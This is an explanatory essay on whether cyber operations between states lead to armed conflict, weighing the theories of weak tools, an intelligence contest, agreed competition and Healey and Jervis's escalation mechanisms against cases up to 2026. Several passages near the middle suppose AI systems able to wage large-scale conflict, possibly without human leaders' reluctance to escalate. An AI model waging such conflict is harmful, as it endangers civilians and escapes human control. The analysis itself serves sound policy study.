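# Do cyber operations lead to armed conflict? The evidence, and what it implies for war between AI powers

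## Cyber operations, armed force and the threshold between them

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage an opponent's systems. States have run such operations against one another for decades, and for much of that time American officials have warned that one would end in disaster. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, wrote of an "electronic Pearl Harbor" in a 2010 book, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Cyber Pearl Harbor'*. The best-known version of the warning is from Panetta (2012), then US defense secretary, whose speech *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* described attackers derailing trains full of lethal chemicals, contaminating city water supplies and shutting down much of the power grid. His worst case, a "cyber Pearl Harbor", was several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack on the United States.

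In 2021, President Joe Biden warned that a serious cyber breach could lead to "a real shooting war" with a major power. *Tripwire for Real War?* (Bajak, 2022) starts from that remark and describes how "fuzzy" the rules for cyber operations are.

No known cyberattack by one state on another has started a war. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (Healey and Jervis, 2020) reports that, by then, no state had responded to another state's cyberattack with kinetic force, such as bombs, missiles or troops. Responses to even the most provocative incidents had been mild, though stronger ones may have been covert and remain unknown. Healey and Jervis count themselves among the pessimists about cyber conflict, which makes their account somewhat more credible.

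On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers changed the defrosting controls of commercial refrigerators at about 700 French shops, spoiling food worth tens of millions of euros and starting at least 15 fires. French authorities publicly blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards on 9 November (Matthews, 2026, *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open*), and Iran denied it. France, which has nuclear weapons and belongs to NATO, responded publicly by issuing arrest warrants for three Iranians, summoning the Iranian ambassador and threatening further EU sanctions (ABC News, 2026, *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France*).

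So the claim about war still holds in early December 2026, but the stronger claim, that nobody answers hacking with force, needs qualifying. Israel bombed a Hamas hacking cell in 2019. Healey and Jervis treat that case separately because Hamas is not a state and Israel gave enough warning for the building to be empty. In June 2026, Israel National News reported the killing of a hacker group's leader in *Commander of Handala hacker group eliminated* (2026). Killing a hacker is a use of force, though it falls far short of going to war over a hack.

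Some scholars think warnings of cyber catastrophe deserve more suspicion. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) describes a story repeated in US cyber policy for thirty years, in which catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and only the aftermath will move Washington to act. Lawson was responding to an October 2026 news report that AI companies were rehearsing for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, probably a cyberattack on finance, the internet or utilities, which they expected within a year. Thirty years of failed predictions are a good reason to distrust the next one, but a weaker reason if attackers' abilities are changing fast, because the failures are then evidence about an older kind of attacker.

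Studies of state cyber incidents mostly sort operations into espionage, disruption and degradation. Espionage is the theft of information. *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks* (Ma, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the CIA and two other US intelligence bodies were dealing with a breach that had exposed some of their unclassified material. Disruption temporarily interrupts a service. In 2012, for instance, attackers flooded the websites of large US banks with traffic, and customers had trouble using them. Degradation damages or destroys systems or data. Panetta's example was Shamoon, a virus that overwrote files on more than 30,000 computers at Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, with an image of a burning American flag, and Aramco had to replace the machines.

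A victim often can't tell at first which of these it is facing. When the US Air Force found intruders in Cloud One, its main cloud computing platform, in the autumn of 2026, Ma reported that nobody could say who they were, how far they had got or whether they had taken anything. The intruders had reached the layer that controls the whole platform, from which they could in theory check which military aircraft were ready to fly. Both a spy and a saboteur would want that access.

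### What counts as escalation

Much of the disagreement over whether cyber operations "escalate" comes from loose use of the word. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008), a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that "crosses threshold(s) considered significant by one or more of the participants". More violence is therefore not always escalation. In the Second World War, for example, American submarines went from sinking very little Japanese shipping to destroying Japan's economy, but no single sinking crossed such a threshold.

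A conflict can escalate because one side thinks the other has crossed a line, even if the other did not know the line existed. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners chose cruise missiles for one air-defence target because they suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders, who had not yet seen cruise missiles used in that conflict, read them as a major escalation. Morgan and colleagues call this inadvertent escalation, in which one side deliberately does something it considers unprovocative and the other sees it as a serious step. Accidental escalation starts with an effect that commanders did not intend, such as bombing the wrong building. The closest cyber equivalent is malicious code that spreads far beyond its target.

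A cyber conflict can escalate in two ways. It can grow more intense inside computer networks, as when a state that used to steal files begins to wipe them, or it can spread beyond them, as when a state answers a cyber operation with missiles. The second is called cross-domain escalation. Healey and Jervis note that writers on cyber conflict have borrowed the Cold War terms "vertical" and "horizontal" for these two forms of escalation, although strategists originally used "horizontal" for the geographic spread of a war.

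Some of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists disappears once worsening cyberattacks are distinguished from escalation to armed force. Pessimists are right that attacks have worsened over two decades, a trend that Healey and Jervis compare to a ratchet. Their examples include the US-Israeli Stuxnet operation, which physically damaged Iran's nuclear programme; Russia's winter attack on the Ukrainian power grid; North Korea's WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals; and Russia's NotPetya, which caused havoc around the world. Optimists are also right that none of the victims responded to these attacks with armed force.

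Scholars also disagree, to a lesser extent, about whether escalation must be a response to something. Martin Libicki, another scholar of cyber conflict, counts an event as escalation only if it responds to an earlier one. Healey and Jervis doubt that this condition is needed, and Morgan and colleagues allow for escalation by one side alone, whatever the enemy does. But anyone asking whether cyberattacks *provoke* force does need to show a causal link, because states that hack each other are often already exchanging fire, and a bombing a week after a hack may be unrelated to it.

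### The threshold in law and in NATO

Officials often describe cyber operations as "below the threshold" of war. The phrase can refer to at least two legal thresholds. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". In 1986 the International Court of Justice held, in a case between Nicaragua and the United States, that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. On that view, a state can suffer an illegal use of force and still have no right to respond with force. The United States rejects this distinction and holds that any illegal use of force may justify self-defence. A victim of anything milder can protest, impose sanctions and prosecute, roughly as France did in November 2026.

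Governments drafted the UN Charter in 1945 with armies in mind, so lawyers usually apply it to cyber operations by comparing their effects with those of physical force. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of how international law applies to cyber warfare, treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects match those of a physical use of force. This test works well for an operation that kills people or wrecks machinery, but badly for wiped data, a frozen payment system or a long run of small intrusions that add up to a large loss. Stuxnet did physical damage, and the manual's experts agreed that it was a use of force but still disagreed over whether it was an armed attack.

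National governments have set their own thresholds, usually leaving themselves some discretion. Panetta said in 2012 that the United States needed the option to act against an imminent cyberattack that would cause significant physical destruction on its soil or kill its citizens, but he did not promise that it would act.

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, members pledge to assist any ally that comes under "armed attack", as NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* explains. Each ally decides for itself what help to send, so invoking the article would not commit any of them to bombing. Since 2014 the allies have accepted that a cyberattack could qualify, case by case, but they have not published how severe it would have to be. The Italian press noted this after the refrigerator attacks, as in Zazoom's *Il dilemma Nato sull'articolo 5 per scatenare la risposta cyber* (2026). In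 September 2026 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, declined to say whether an attack of an ambiguous kind would trigger Article 5, according to BlackSeaNews' *Рютте відмовився відповісти, чи буде активовано статтю 5*. In July 2026 the allies had condemned Russian cyber activity as a threat to their security, in NATO's *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026), but a "threat" is legally much weaker than an armed attack.

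Keeping a threshold vague prevents an attacker from knowing exactly how much it could get away with. But Morgan and colleagues trace inadvertent escalation largely to vague thresholds and recommend making them clear. They acknowledge that governments often don't know their own thresholds until something happens. In 2008, they observed that American analysts could not say with certainty how their own government would react to the destruction of its satellites. Rutte may have been withholding NATO's answer, or NATO may not have one yet.

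### Attribution, dyads and firebreaks

A state must identify its attacker before it can retaliate. Attribution means working out who carried out an operation, or saying so publicly, and the gap between the two can be long. France took four weeks to name Iran. ABC News reported that the hackers France blamed had worked behind front groups posing as vigilantes. *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) distinguishes uncertainty about the culprit from deniability, the attacker's political ability to disclaim the act. A victim can be sure who attacked it and still face a denial. It may also be unable to publish its evidence without exposing an unrepaired flaw in its systems or revealing how it detects intruders. The "gray zone" of the title is aggression deliberately kept short of open war, through proxies, sabotage and cyber operations. General Sir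 Rob Magowan, who commands Britain's cyber and specialist forces, described this condition to a broadcaster in November 2026: "I wouldn't say we're at war, but we're not at peace either." Matthews reported both the remark and Magowan's confirmation that Britain was conducting offensive operations.

Researchers who count attacks and replies usually work with dyads, which are pairs of states treated as one unit, such as the United States and Iran or India and Pakistan. This lets them examine whether a hack by one state changed how the other behaved. The method works less well when a third party is involved. Shamoon, which American officials tied to Iran, belongs to the Iranian–Saudi dyad even though it displayed a burning American flag on the screens.

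A firebreak is a threshold between kinds of weapon that leaders hesitate to cross even when the weapons on either side would do the same damage. The standard example is the threshold between conventional and nuclear weapons. The first firebombing of Tokyo, in March 1945, caused more death and damage than any later air raid, including the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, yet Morgan and colleagues note that both governments saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase. If a similar firebreak separates cyber operations from kinetic ones, a state might bomb a country that bombed its power station but hold back from bombing one that caused the same blackout by hacking it. This fits poorly with the legal test, under which equal effects should count equally. Researchers have used survey experiments to try to find out whether people treat the two kinds of attack differently.

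### Where the views part

The most empirical dispute is over how rare armed responses to cyber operations are. Nobody in this debate claims that they are common, but the count depends on whether strikes on non-state hackers are included, how pairs of states already at war are treated, and how many operations and responses remain secret. Compilers of incident datasets have had to choose how to handle each of these issues.

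It is harder to explain why cyber operations rarely lead to armed conflict. Healey and Jervis collect several explanations. Joshua Rovner sees cyber rivalry as an intelligence contest in which states behave as they do in spying, which does not normally lead to war. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue for an "agreed competition", in which states have tacitly accepted constant activity under an upper limit. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen describe cyber operations as off-ramps that let a leader respond to a provocation without using military force. Others attribute the restraint to the weakness of the tools, which are slow to prepare and unreliable in their effects. There may also be a selection effect, since perhaps attackers have launched only the operations they expected to get away with. In that case, the record shows that they judged their victims well, but it is weak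 evidence of what would follow a bolder attack.

All of these findings describe ordinary times. They may not hold in a militarized crisis, when the stakes are high, time is short and war is more likely. Healey and Jervis argue that cyber capabilities that relieve pressure in peacetime can add to it in a crisis, because states are more likely to misread each other and have less chance to reconsider. If they are right, decades of peacetime incidents are poor evidence of how cyber operations would affect a crisis.

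The explanations also have different implications for AI powers, meaning AI systems able to wage large-scale conflict, or states and factions that rely on such systems to do so. If peace has held because cyber tools are weak, it should not be expected to last once attackers have much better ones. A firebreak might survive better tools, since it never depended on how much damage they could do, but it is a reluctance found in human leaders, and nobody has shown that an AI system would share it. An agreed competition requires two sides to have learned each other's limits over years of practice, which new kinds of combatant would not have had.

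A war confined to networks would not necessarily be harmless, though people often assume that it would. Matthews reported that in November 2026 an extortion attack on the computers of a district hospital in Greiz, Germany, forced it to suspend emergency admissions, and an ambulance had to go elsewhere.

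## The view that cyber conflict stays limited because of its tools and purposes

Scholars who expect cyber conflict to stay limited agree more on the forecast than on the reasons for it. The reason could be weak tools, the habits of spying or a tacit upper limit. As long as cyberattacks stay fairly weak, all three explanations predict the same peaceful record, so it is hard to tell from the record which is correct.

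### Weak tools

In a 2019 article, *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan argued that cyber conflict stays limited because its tools are weak. They developed the argument into a book, *Escalation dynamics in cyberspace* (Lonergan and Lonergan, 2023); Borghard now publishes as Erica Lonergan. The argument concerns a government that wants to retaliate for a cyberattack, and it has four steps.

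A government may not have a suitable cyber operation ready when it wants one. Shutting down another country's air defences by hacking takes years of investment, a mature organisation and access planted in advance, according to *Putin’s invasion of Ukraine didn’t rely on cyberwarfare. Here’s why* (Lonergan, Lonergan and colleagues, 2022). An artillery crew can turn the same gun on a different power substation, but a hacking team that has no way into that particular substation must first find one.

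Even if a government has a cyber operation ready, the effects are hard to predict and usually modest. *The Cyber Escalation Fallacy* (Lonergan 2022) gives two examples from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Hackers with apparent links to Russia attacked Viasat, whose satellites supplied internet service to the Ukrainian military, but the outage was temporary and the army could still communicate. In April 2022, Russian hackers got into the systems of a company that delivers power to two million Ukrainians, but defenders stopped them before they did any damage.

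A state also gives something up when it uses a cyber capability. Sabotaging a network usually reveals that the state was inside, so it loses the chance to keep spying from there. It also exposes its code to anyone who can copy it. Many of the tools Russia used against Ukraine were in use in at least 25 other countries by 2023, according to *On the Promises and Consequences of the Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace*, an article by Louise Marie Hurel for RUSI, a London defence think tank.

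The last step in the argument is that retaliating with armed force is rarely worth the risk, because cyber operations do so little harm. For example, after North Korean attacks on its banks, broadcasters and government websites in 2011 and 2013, South Korea did little more than say or hint who was responsible.

Only this last step gives a reason not to send missiles. The other three explain why hacking back is unsatisfying, and on their own they could even make a government more likely to use force, since an angry leader with no cyber option available can still order an air strike. So the case against cross-domain escalation depends on the damage staying low, and it hasn't always. NotPetya cost more than $10 billion by Lonergan's own account, yet no victim responded with force. Perhaps $10 billion spread across many companies and countries still counts as tolerable harm, or perhaps something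 besides low damage restrained the victims.

In 2022, Lonergan wrote that cyber operations "rarely break things, and don't kill people." In October 2026, hackers started fires in French shops by changing the settings on refrigerators, though these were not well-defended military targets. The claim that cyber tools are weak therefore seems less convincing than it did in 2022. France responded with arrest warrants, however, so the prediction about how governments respond has held up.

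### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer (2021), in *The Subversive Trilemma*, attributes the weakness of cyber operations to how hacking works. A hacker makes a rival's own machines do something harmful, and must do it in secret, because a victim who notices can delete the malicious code and repair the flaw the hacker used. Working this way is cheaper and less risky than using force, but it also limits what hacking can achieve. Maschmeyer measures these limits with three variables. Speed is how quickly an operation has effects after it starts. Intensity combines how badly it hurts each target with how many targets it reaches. Control is the attacker's command of both the target system and the consequences.

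Improving any one of speed, intensity and control tends to worsen the other two. Attackers in a hurry have less time to study the system, so they make mistakes and the victim is more likely to notice the intrusion. Those who want to hit more machines must break into more machines, and each break-in is another chance of discovery. Those who want precision need longer for reconnaissance and usually have to leave some targets alone. Attackers who pursue both speed and intensity lose more control than those who pursue only one.

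Maschmeyer tested this on five Russian operations against Ukraine, where the limits should have been at their weakest. The two countries are close in language, many Ukrainian plants run on Russian technology, and the hacking group Sandworm, part of Russian military intelligence, had seven years to improve. Four of the five went like this:

| Operation | Time taken | Intensity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
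| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Few systems, severe effect | Partly worked; over within 20 hours |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Large scale, severe effect | Worked; over within 6 hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Large scale, most severe effect | Partly worked; over within 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Largest scale, moderate effect | Destroyed data for good; unintended damage |

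The hackers who attacked the election commission moved fast, overlooked a security measure and failed to affect the vote. The 2015 attack on the grid took a year and a half to produce a blackout of a few hours. A more ambitious attempt took 31 months and produced a 75-minute blackout. The hackers behind NotPetya worked quickly and on a huge scale, but lost control of the malware. Maschmeyer rates the strategic value of the first three operations as negligible, and finds that cyber operations contributed nothing to Russia's seizure of Crimea.

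These cases are good evidence that intense attacks are hard to control, but weaker evidence for a regular trade-off. If the trade-off held, the slowest operation should have given the attackers more control than it did. Maschmeyer can answer that it was also the most ambitious, but a rule with three variables can easily fit a handful of cases. Some of the slowness may also have nothing to do with hacking itself. An article in War on the Rocks acknowledges that US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, takes weeks or months over operations that could help in hours, but attributes this to habits of patience inherited from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service.

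Jason Healey (2022) objected on the Lawfare website that Maschmeyer's low opinion of cyber operations ignored several key factors. In reply, Maschmeyer (2022) accepted that states can use cyber operations in many situations, but maintained that they become less effective as the goal becomes more important and more urgent. Goals in a crisis are both important and urgent, so if Maschmeyer is right, leaders will find careful operations too slow and quick ones weak or unreliable.

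Maschmeyer's limits make cyber operations disappointing for attackers, but not necessarily safe. An attacker that gives up control to gain speed and intensity can cause damage nobody intended, as NotPetya did, and that is how accidental escalation starts. The limits also come largely from the skilled human labour that reconnaissance and coding require, so advances in AI could weaken this explanation more than the others.

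### The intelligence contest

In *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest*, the political scientist Joshua Rovner (2019) turns to the history of spying to explain why governments tolerate cyber operations that work, such as the theft of secrets on an enormous scale. The weakness of cyber tools can't explain that tolerance. Rovner wrote the article after a year as a visiting scholar at the NSA and Cyber Command, and found it peculiar that analysts and government organisations used theories about military force to explain activity that mostly had little to do with force.

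An intelligence contest, in Rovner's definition, has five elements:

- Rivals race to collect more and better information.
- They race to exploit it to improve their relative position.
- They covertly undermine each other's morale, institutions and alliances.
- They disable each other's capabilities through sabotage.
- They put assets in place so that they can collect intelligence if a conflict comes.

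Rovner restated the list in *Policy Roundtable*, a debate by Chesney, Smeets and colleagues, where the fourth element covers only sabotage of a rival's *intelligence* capabilities. Yet Rovner's examples include attacks on uranium centrifuges and an oil company's office computers, which are not intelligence capabilities. The comparison with spying is easiest to accept for theft and hardest for sabotage.

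States have several reasons to tolerate spying. Threats to punish it with violence aren't believable, and Rovner (2020) writes in *The Intelligence Contest in Cyberspace* that this is probably why small states have spied on large ones for centuries. Neither side really wants spying to end, either. Michael Warner, Cyber Command's historian, observes in the roundtable that ending it would require each rival to give up its own stolen knowledge, and that the vigilance needed to stop every enemy spy wouldn't be worth the effort. Rival services also work out informal rules over time. During the Cold War, American and Soviet officers expected aggressive treatment from each other's counterintelligence, but they left family members alone. A service that broke such a rule could expect diplomatic trouble that outweighed the value of whatever it had learned.

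Secrecy also gives the victim's leaders room to hold back, because the public can't demand revenge for an attack it doesn't know about. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018), in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*, disagree with Rovner about much else, but they also expect leaders to settle more readily when only they can detect the damage. Ambiguity about the attacker has a similar effect, because a government that isn't sure who attacked it, or can pretend not to be, has time to find out what the other side wants. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, many experts expected attacks on Americans in the Middle East. Lonergan writes that within a day observers saw Iranian hackers probing for weaknesses, which annoyed Washington without forcing it to respond.

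This room shrinks as attacks get bigger. For example, nobody could have kept the spoiled food in 700 French shops a secret. In their introduction to the roundtable, Robert Chesney and Max Smeets suspect that secrecy and scale generally conflict, and complain that no contributor deals with this properly.

Rovner argues that states can deter a major attack on critical infrastructure because it would threaten civilians and invite "a ferocious response." If rules were taking hold among hackers, he says, a smaller share of state attacks would hit private companies, damaging attacks would become rare, and states would stop releasing malware they could not control. If France is right that Iran attacked French shops, that operation is evidence against the first two changes. One case is weak evidence, but the worsening of attacks that Healey and Jervis described doesn't look much like two spy services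 developing rules either.

Rovner's critics mostly argue about scale. Warner argues in the roundtable that spying stayed tolerable partly because secrecy kept the operations small. The internet removed that limit, and by the end of the 2016 election a Russian propaganda company in St Petersburg could reach millions of Americans through social media. Warner thinks this has become a struggle between liberal and anti-liberal governments, closer to a cold war than to a spy game, that could but need not lead to fighting. Jon Lindsay, another contributor, accepts the numbers but disagrees with Warner's conclusion, because he thinks the politics of deception stay the same however many people are deceived. Lindsay also suspects that Cyber Command has its own reasons to call its work military, much as the US Air Force once promoted strategic bombing partly because a service that could win wars alone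 deserved its own budget.

I find the question of who would obey the rules more useful than the quarrel over definitions. In October 2016, the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked household devices, knocked out a major internet company. It grew out of code that three American students had written to sabotage rival hosts of the game Minecraft. Nina Kollars uses this example in the roundtable to show how many kinds of actors take part in cyber conflict. Tacit understandings between Moscow and Washington do not bind students like these. RUSI's article adds that such understandings may not describe how most governments behave either, since many buy hacking tools mainly to watch their own citizens.

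### Agreed competition

Michael Fischerkeller, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Richard Harknett, a political scientist, think states have found a limit to cyber conflict by trial and error. They draw on the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn's idea of an "agreed battle", in which both sides accept limits on their fighting. In Kahn's account, each side has to come to recognise which moves the other would accept and which it would treat as escalation, but they don't need a treaty or even a full understanding of the terms.

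Fischerkeller and Harknett apply this to hacking and call the result agreed competition. One state acts, its rival ignores it, protests or hits back, and both adjust. The ceiling, they argue, is any effect equivalent to an armed attack. States can gain a good deal without crossing it, by reaching more systems or working through third parties' computers. A state that crosses it faces a long and expensive cyber war with few lasting gains, and gives its opponent a legal case for using missiles in self-defence. Starting a fight would also defeat the purpose of a state that wants to weaken its rival without one.

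Fischerkeller and Harknett also argue that no state can stay out of the competition, because networks keep states in constant contact and one that only waits for attacks will lose ground. In 2018 Cyber Command adopted a strategy of "persistent engagement," which means working against hostile hackers continuously and as close to their own networks as possible. The two defended the strategy and later explained the thinking behind it in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), written with Emily Goldman. Critics feared that the strategy would provoke military escalation, but Lonergan noted four years after its adoption that it had not.

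There is less evidence that states share a limit on cyber operations than that they have stayed at peace. Fischerkeller and Harknett list three operations that exceeded the limit by doing physical damage: a pipeline explosion in Turkey in 2008, Stuxnet, and an attack on a German steel mill that came to light in 2014. None led to escalation, and they take this as a sign that states can manage a breach and go back to competing. But if states can repeatedly exceed the limit without much consequence, the limit may not be what keeps the peace. The steel mill is an especially poor example of two rivals bargaining, because the victim is unnamed and the attacker unidentified.

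Under their theory, a state that keeps losing power relative to its rivals might still see no option but to launch something equivalent to an armed attack. Persistent engagement should prevent this by keeping any state from falling too far behind. A state that became very good at persistent engagement would therefore have to hold back, or it would push a rival into that position.

In *Assumptions and hypotheticals* (Gambrill and Schroeder, 2022), a collection of expert views for the Atlantic Council, Fischerkeller also limits the claim to day-to-day competition. He writes that the record supports it there, but that no evidence supports it for militarized crises, where relying on it could be disastrous. Erica Lonergan agrees with him about peacetime but not about crises, the situation that matters most. In the same collection, she sees emerging evidence that cyber operations can help to calm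 a crisis.

### Whether cyber campaigns bring strategic gains

Both schools expect states to stay below the level of armed conflict, but they disagree about how much states can gain there. Rovner and Lindsay see a contest for information with limited gains, while Fischerkeller and Harknett see a contest that can shift the balance of power.

The sceptics point out that hacking is a poor way to coerce anyone, because a threat to hack a particular system invites its owner to repair it. They also doubt that deception can be scaled up, since important targets are better guarded and each well-defended network needs its own deception. Fischerkeller and Harknett reply in the roundtable that coercion is the wrong test. They compare cyber operations to a *fait accompli*, in which a state takes something and keeps it because the victim doesn't notice or can't or won't respond. Many such thefts may add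 up to something significant, even if each one is trivial.

North Korea is their strongest example. A UN panel estimated in 2019 that it had raised $2 billion for its weapons programmes by stealing from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges and laundering the proceeds. The sanctions were meant to deny it that money. China's theft of designs from hundreds or thousands of American companies is a larger but less certain example, because a country that steals a design may not be able to build from it, and Rovner describes China's military results as mixed.

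Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers study different kinds of operations. Maschmeyer, who finds that cyber operations have little strategic value, studied attempts to disrupt or damage and deliberately excluded operations that only collect information. Fischerkeller and Harknett draw their strongest examples from theft. Theft may well be strategically useful while sabotage mostly isn't. That would also help explain why cyber conflict stays limited, since states would gain most from the operations least likely to provoke a military response.

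The dispute still matters for the risk of war. A losing state can tolerate its rival's gains if they are small. But if the gains accumulate, as Fischerkeller and Harknett believe, a state could be losing steadily throughout a long quiet period.

### If cyberattacks became quick, reliable and very damaging

The explanations agree about the past, but they would lead to different forecasts if a state could black out a rival's cities for weeks, at a day's notice, and be confident of hitting nothing else.

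If cyber conflict has stayed limited because its tools are weak, better tools should make it less limited. A victim would have cyber weapons ready for its reply and could trust them to work, so the exchange would probably intensify inside computer networks first. Good cyber weapons might even delay a move to missiles by giving leaders another way to hit back. But the argument that a kinetic reply isn't worth the trouble assumes that cyberattacks do little damage, and it would no longer apply if better weapons did more.

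On Rovner's account, an operation's purpose would matter more than the quality of its tools. States would keep tolerating espionage even if hackers became far better at it. A blackout lasting weeks would fall outside the intelligence contest and under ordinary deterrence, which relies on the fear of a ferocious response and requires the victim to know whom to punish. Secrecy would also no longer help limit the conflict, because no government could quietly overlook a blackout in its capital.

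Agreed competition gives the most hopeful forecast, at least at first. Its ceiling depends on an attack's effects and the victim's possible response, so better tools would make the ceiling easier to exceed without giving a state more reason to exceed it. States would then hold back by choice, as states with bombers already do. But better tools would also let states make gains below the ceiling faster, which would speed up the sustained losses that Fischerkeller and Harknett expect to drive a state to break through it. A fourth explanation, the firebreak, predicts that leaders would hesitate to answer even a devastating cyberattack with bombs.

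NotPetya is the closest thing to a test so far. It was quick by Maschmeyer's standards and very costly, yet no one responded with military force, which counts against the idea that cyber conflict has stayed limited only because the damage has been low. But the harm was mostly financial and spread across many countries at once, and its creators had lost control of it, so victims could treat it as an accident. In Gambrill and Schroeder's collection, Fischerkeller suggests that NATO members might well treat a costly spillover as an accident in ordinary times, but would be more willing to invoke Article 5 if it happened during a crisis with Russia.

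## The view that cyber operations can start or widen a war under some conditions

Fischerkeller's distinction between ordinary times and crises is close to the pessimists' main argument. Most pessimists accept that cyber operations have stayed short of war. But they think this is because the states with the best hackers have mostly not wanted to fight each other since the Cold War ended, and that this could change.

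### Healey and Jervis's four mechanisms

Healey and Jervis turned this argument into a framework with four mechanisms: Pressure Release, Spark, Pull Out the Big Guns and Escalation Inversion. Which one operates depends on how close the two rivals are to war.

Pressure Release operates in peacetime, or whenever both sides strongly want to keep a dispute small. Hacking gives a leader who feels pressure to act a way to respond without killing anyone. In June 2019, after Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, President Donald Trump cancelled air strikes because they might have killed about 150 people, but let a cyber operation against Iranian computer systems go ahead. Iran did not respond violently. Iran seems to have used hacking the same way. In 2020, American and allied officials told The New York Times that Iran's supreme leader had blocked any large, direct retaliation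 against the United States and was allowing only cyber activity. Healey and Jervis accept the optimists' explanations for this calm, but only if the next few decades generally resemble the last few.

In the Spark mechanism, competition between hackers becomes serious enough to cause a crisis by itself. No cyber operation has yet led two states to war, so Healey and Jervis argue from the trend toward larger cyber forces and bolder operations. The US military's central cyber force had no troops in 1988, 25 in 1998, about 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. In 2008, Chinese hackers broke into the Obama and McCain presidential campaigns and quietly collected information. In 2016, Russian hackers used existing techniques to steal emails, but then released them to influence the election.

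Each side also tends to see only half of the exchange. According to US intelligence agencies, Vladimir Putin was convinced that the Panama Papers, a leak of embarrassing financial records, were an American covert operation. That belief was part of the reason Russia interfered in the 2016 election, and US Cyber Command later disrupted the main Russian "troll farm" in response. Healey and Jervis think that probably only a few dozen American officials know everything their country and a particular rival are doing to each other. Everyone else is likely to mistake some retaliation for unprovoked attacks.

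The worsening of cyberattacks over three decades is good evidence that states are investing more in hacking and taking more risks with it. It is weaker evidence that cyber operations can start or widen a war. An optimist could reply that none of these attacks has led to a war, which shows how much states are willing to tolerate.

Pull Out the Big Guns applies to a crisis that began over something else, such as a disputed island. Governments hold back in peacetime partly because the stakes are too low to justify giving up valuable access to a rival's network. If war looked likely, they would use the capabilities they had been saving and worry less about side effects. Healey and the political scientist Jack Snyder suggest that cyber competition may have stayed below the level of armed attack simply because the major powers were avoiding armed attacks of every kind.

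Healey and Singh (2025) argue in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine supports this view. They take it as a sign that states do not always want to keep cyber operations below the level of armed conflict: "Sometimes, they just want to hurt." But optimists can cite the same war, because Russia became less restrained without gaining better tools, and the early cyberattacks that Lonergan described achieved little. As Maschmeyer's argument would predict, states may use their most powerful cyber capabilities in a crisis and be disappointed by the results.

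Escalation Inversion is the reverse of Pressure Release, and it applies when war looks close. The existence of cyber weapons then makes the crisis worse, because each side thinks it would do better by striking first. A secret flaw in an enemy's software becomes useless once the enemy repairs it, and a country that expects war will be checking its systems. Each side also knows that its rival is thinking the same way. Healey and Jervis compare this to Japan's position in December 1941, when war seemed inevitable and Japan had a reason to use its secret shallow-harbour torpedoes before the other side found out about them.

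In a survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for an equally damaging physical attack. Optimists take this as evidence that cyberattacks are less likely to escalate into armed conflict, but Healey and Jervis point out that an attacker who expects a mild response has more reason to attack.

The military historian Lawrence Freedman doubts that a surprise cyberattack would achieve much, because hackers can't occupy territory. The victim would respond, perhaps with ordinary military force, even while still restoring its power supply. Healey and Jervis answer that it hardly matters whether such an attack would work, as long as leaders believe it might. As evidence of that belief, they cite the growth of cyber forces, the effort to protect infrastructure and almost 30 years of talk about a cyber Pearl Harbor. This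 shows that governments take cyberattacks seriously, but not that any leader expects to gain from striking first, since a government may protect its own power grid without planning to attack another country's.

The disagreement is partly about feedback. Negative feedback pushes relations back to normal after a disturbance, while positive feedback makes the disturbance bigger. In 1978, Jervis argued that a rivalry is "doubly dangerous" when attacking is easier than defending and the two are hard to tell apart. In their 2020 article, Healey and Jervis thought both conditions held in cyberspace. They added that there were many more players than in the Cold War, that states used cyber weapons constantly instead of just storing them, and that even experts couldn't fully understand the systems involved. They tentatively concluded that positive feedback was stronger.

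By 2025, Healey sounded less sure. He and Singh write that feedback has so far been positive inside computer networks and negative outside them, and that it is hard to know which will dominate. They leave open whether AI will help defenders, by finding and repairing flaws, more than it helps attackers. Their caution seems right, but the framework is hard to test because it predicts calm in ordinary years and danger in rare crises, so a long run of ordinary years isn't evidence against it.

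### The cybersecurity dilemma

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival feel less safe. Ben Buchanan applied this idea to hacking in his 2017 book, *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. States break into foreign networks partly for defensive reasons, such as learning what a rival's hackers are planning. But a rival that finds an intruder in its network can't tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing an attack.

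Spying is hard to tell apart from preparing an attack because a serious attack has to start with something very like spying. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) explain in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* that attackers need to study a network from the inside before they can do much damage to it. Stuxnet followed months if not years of espionage in Iran, and its code would have been useless against North Korean centrifuges. A review of the 2015 blackout in Ukraine concluded that the attackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance. Some evidence suggests that they first broke in to spy and only later decided to attack.

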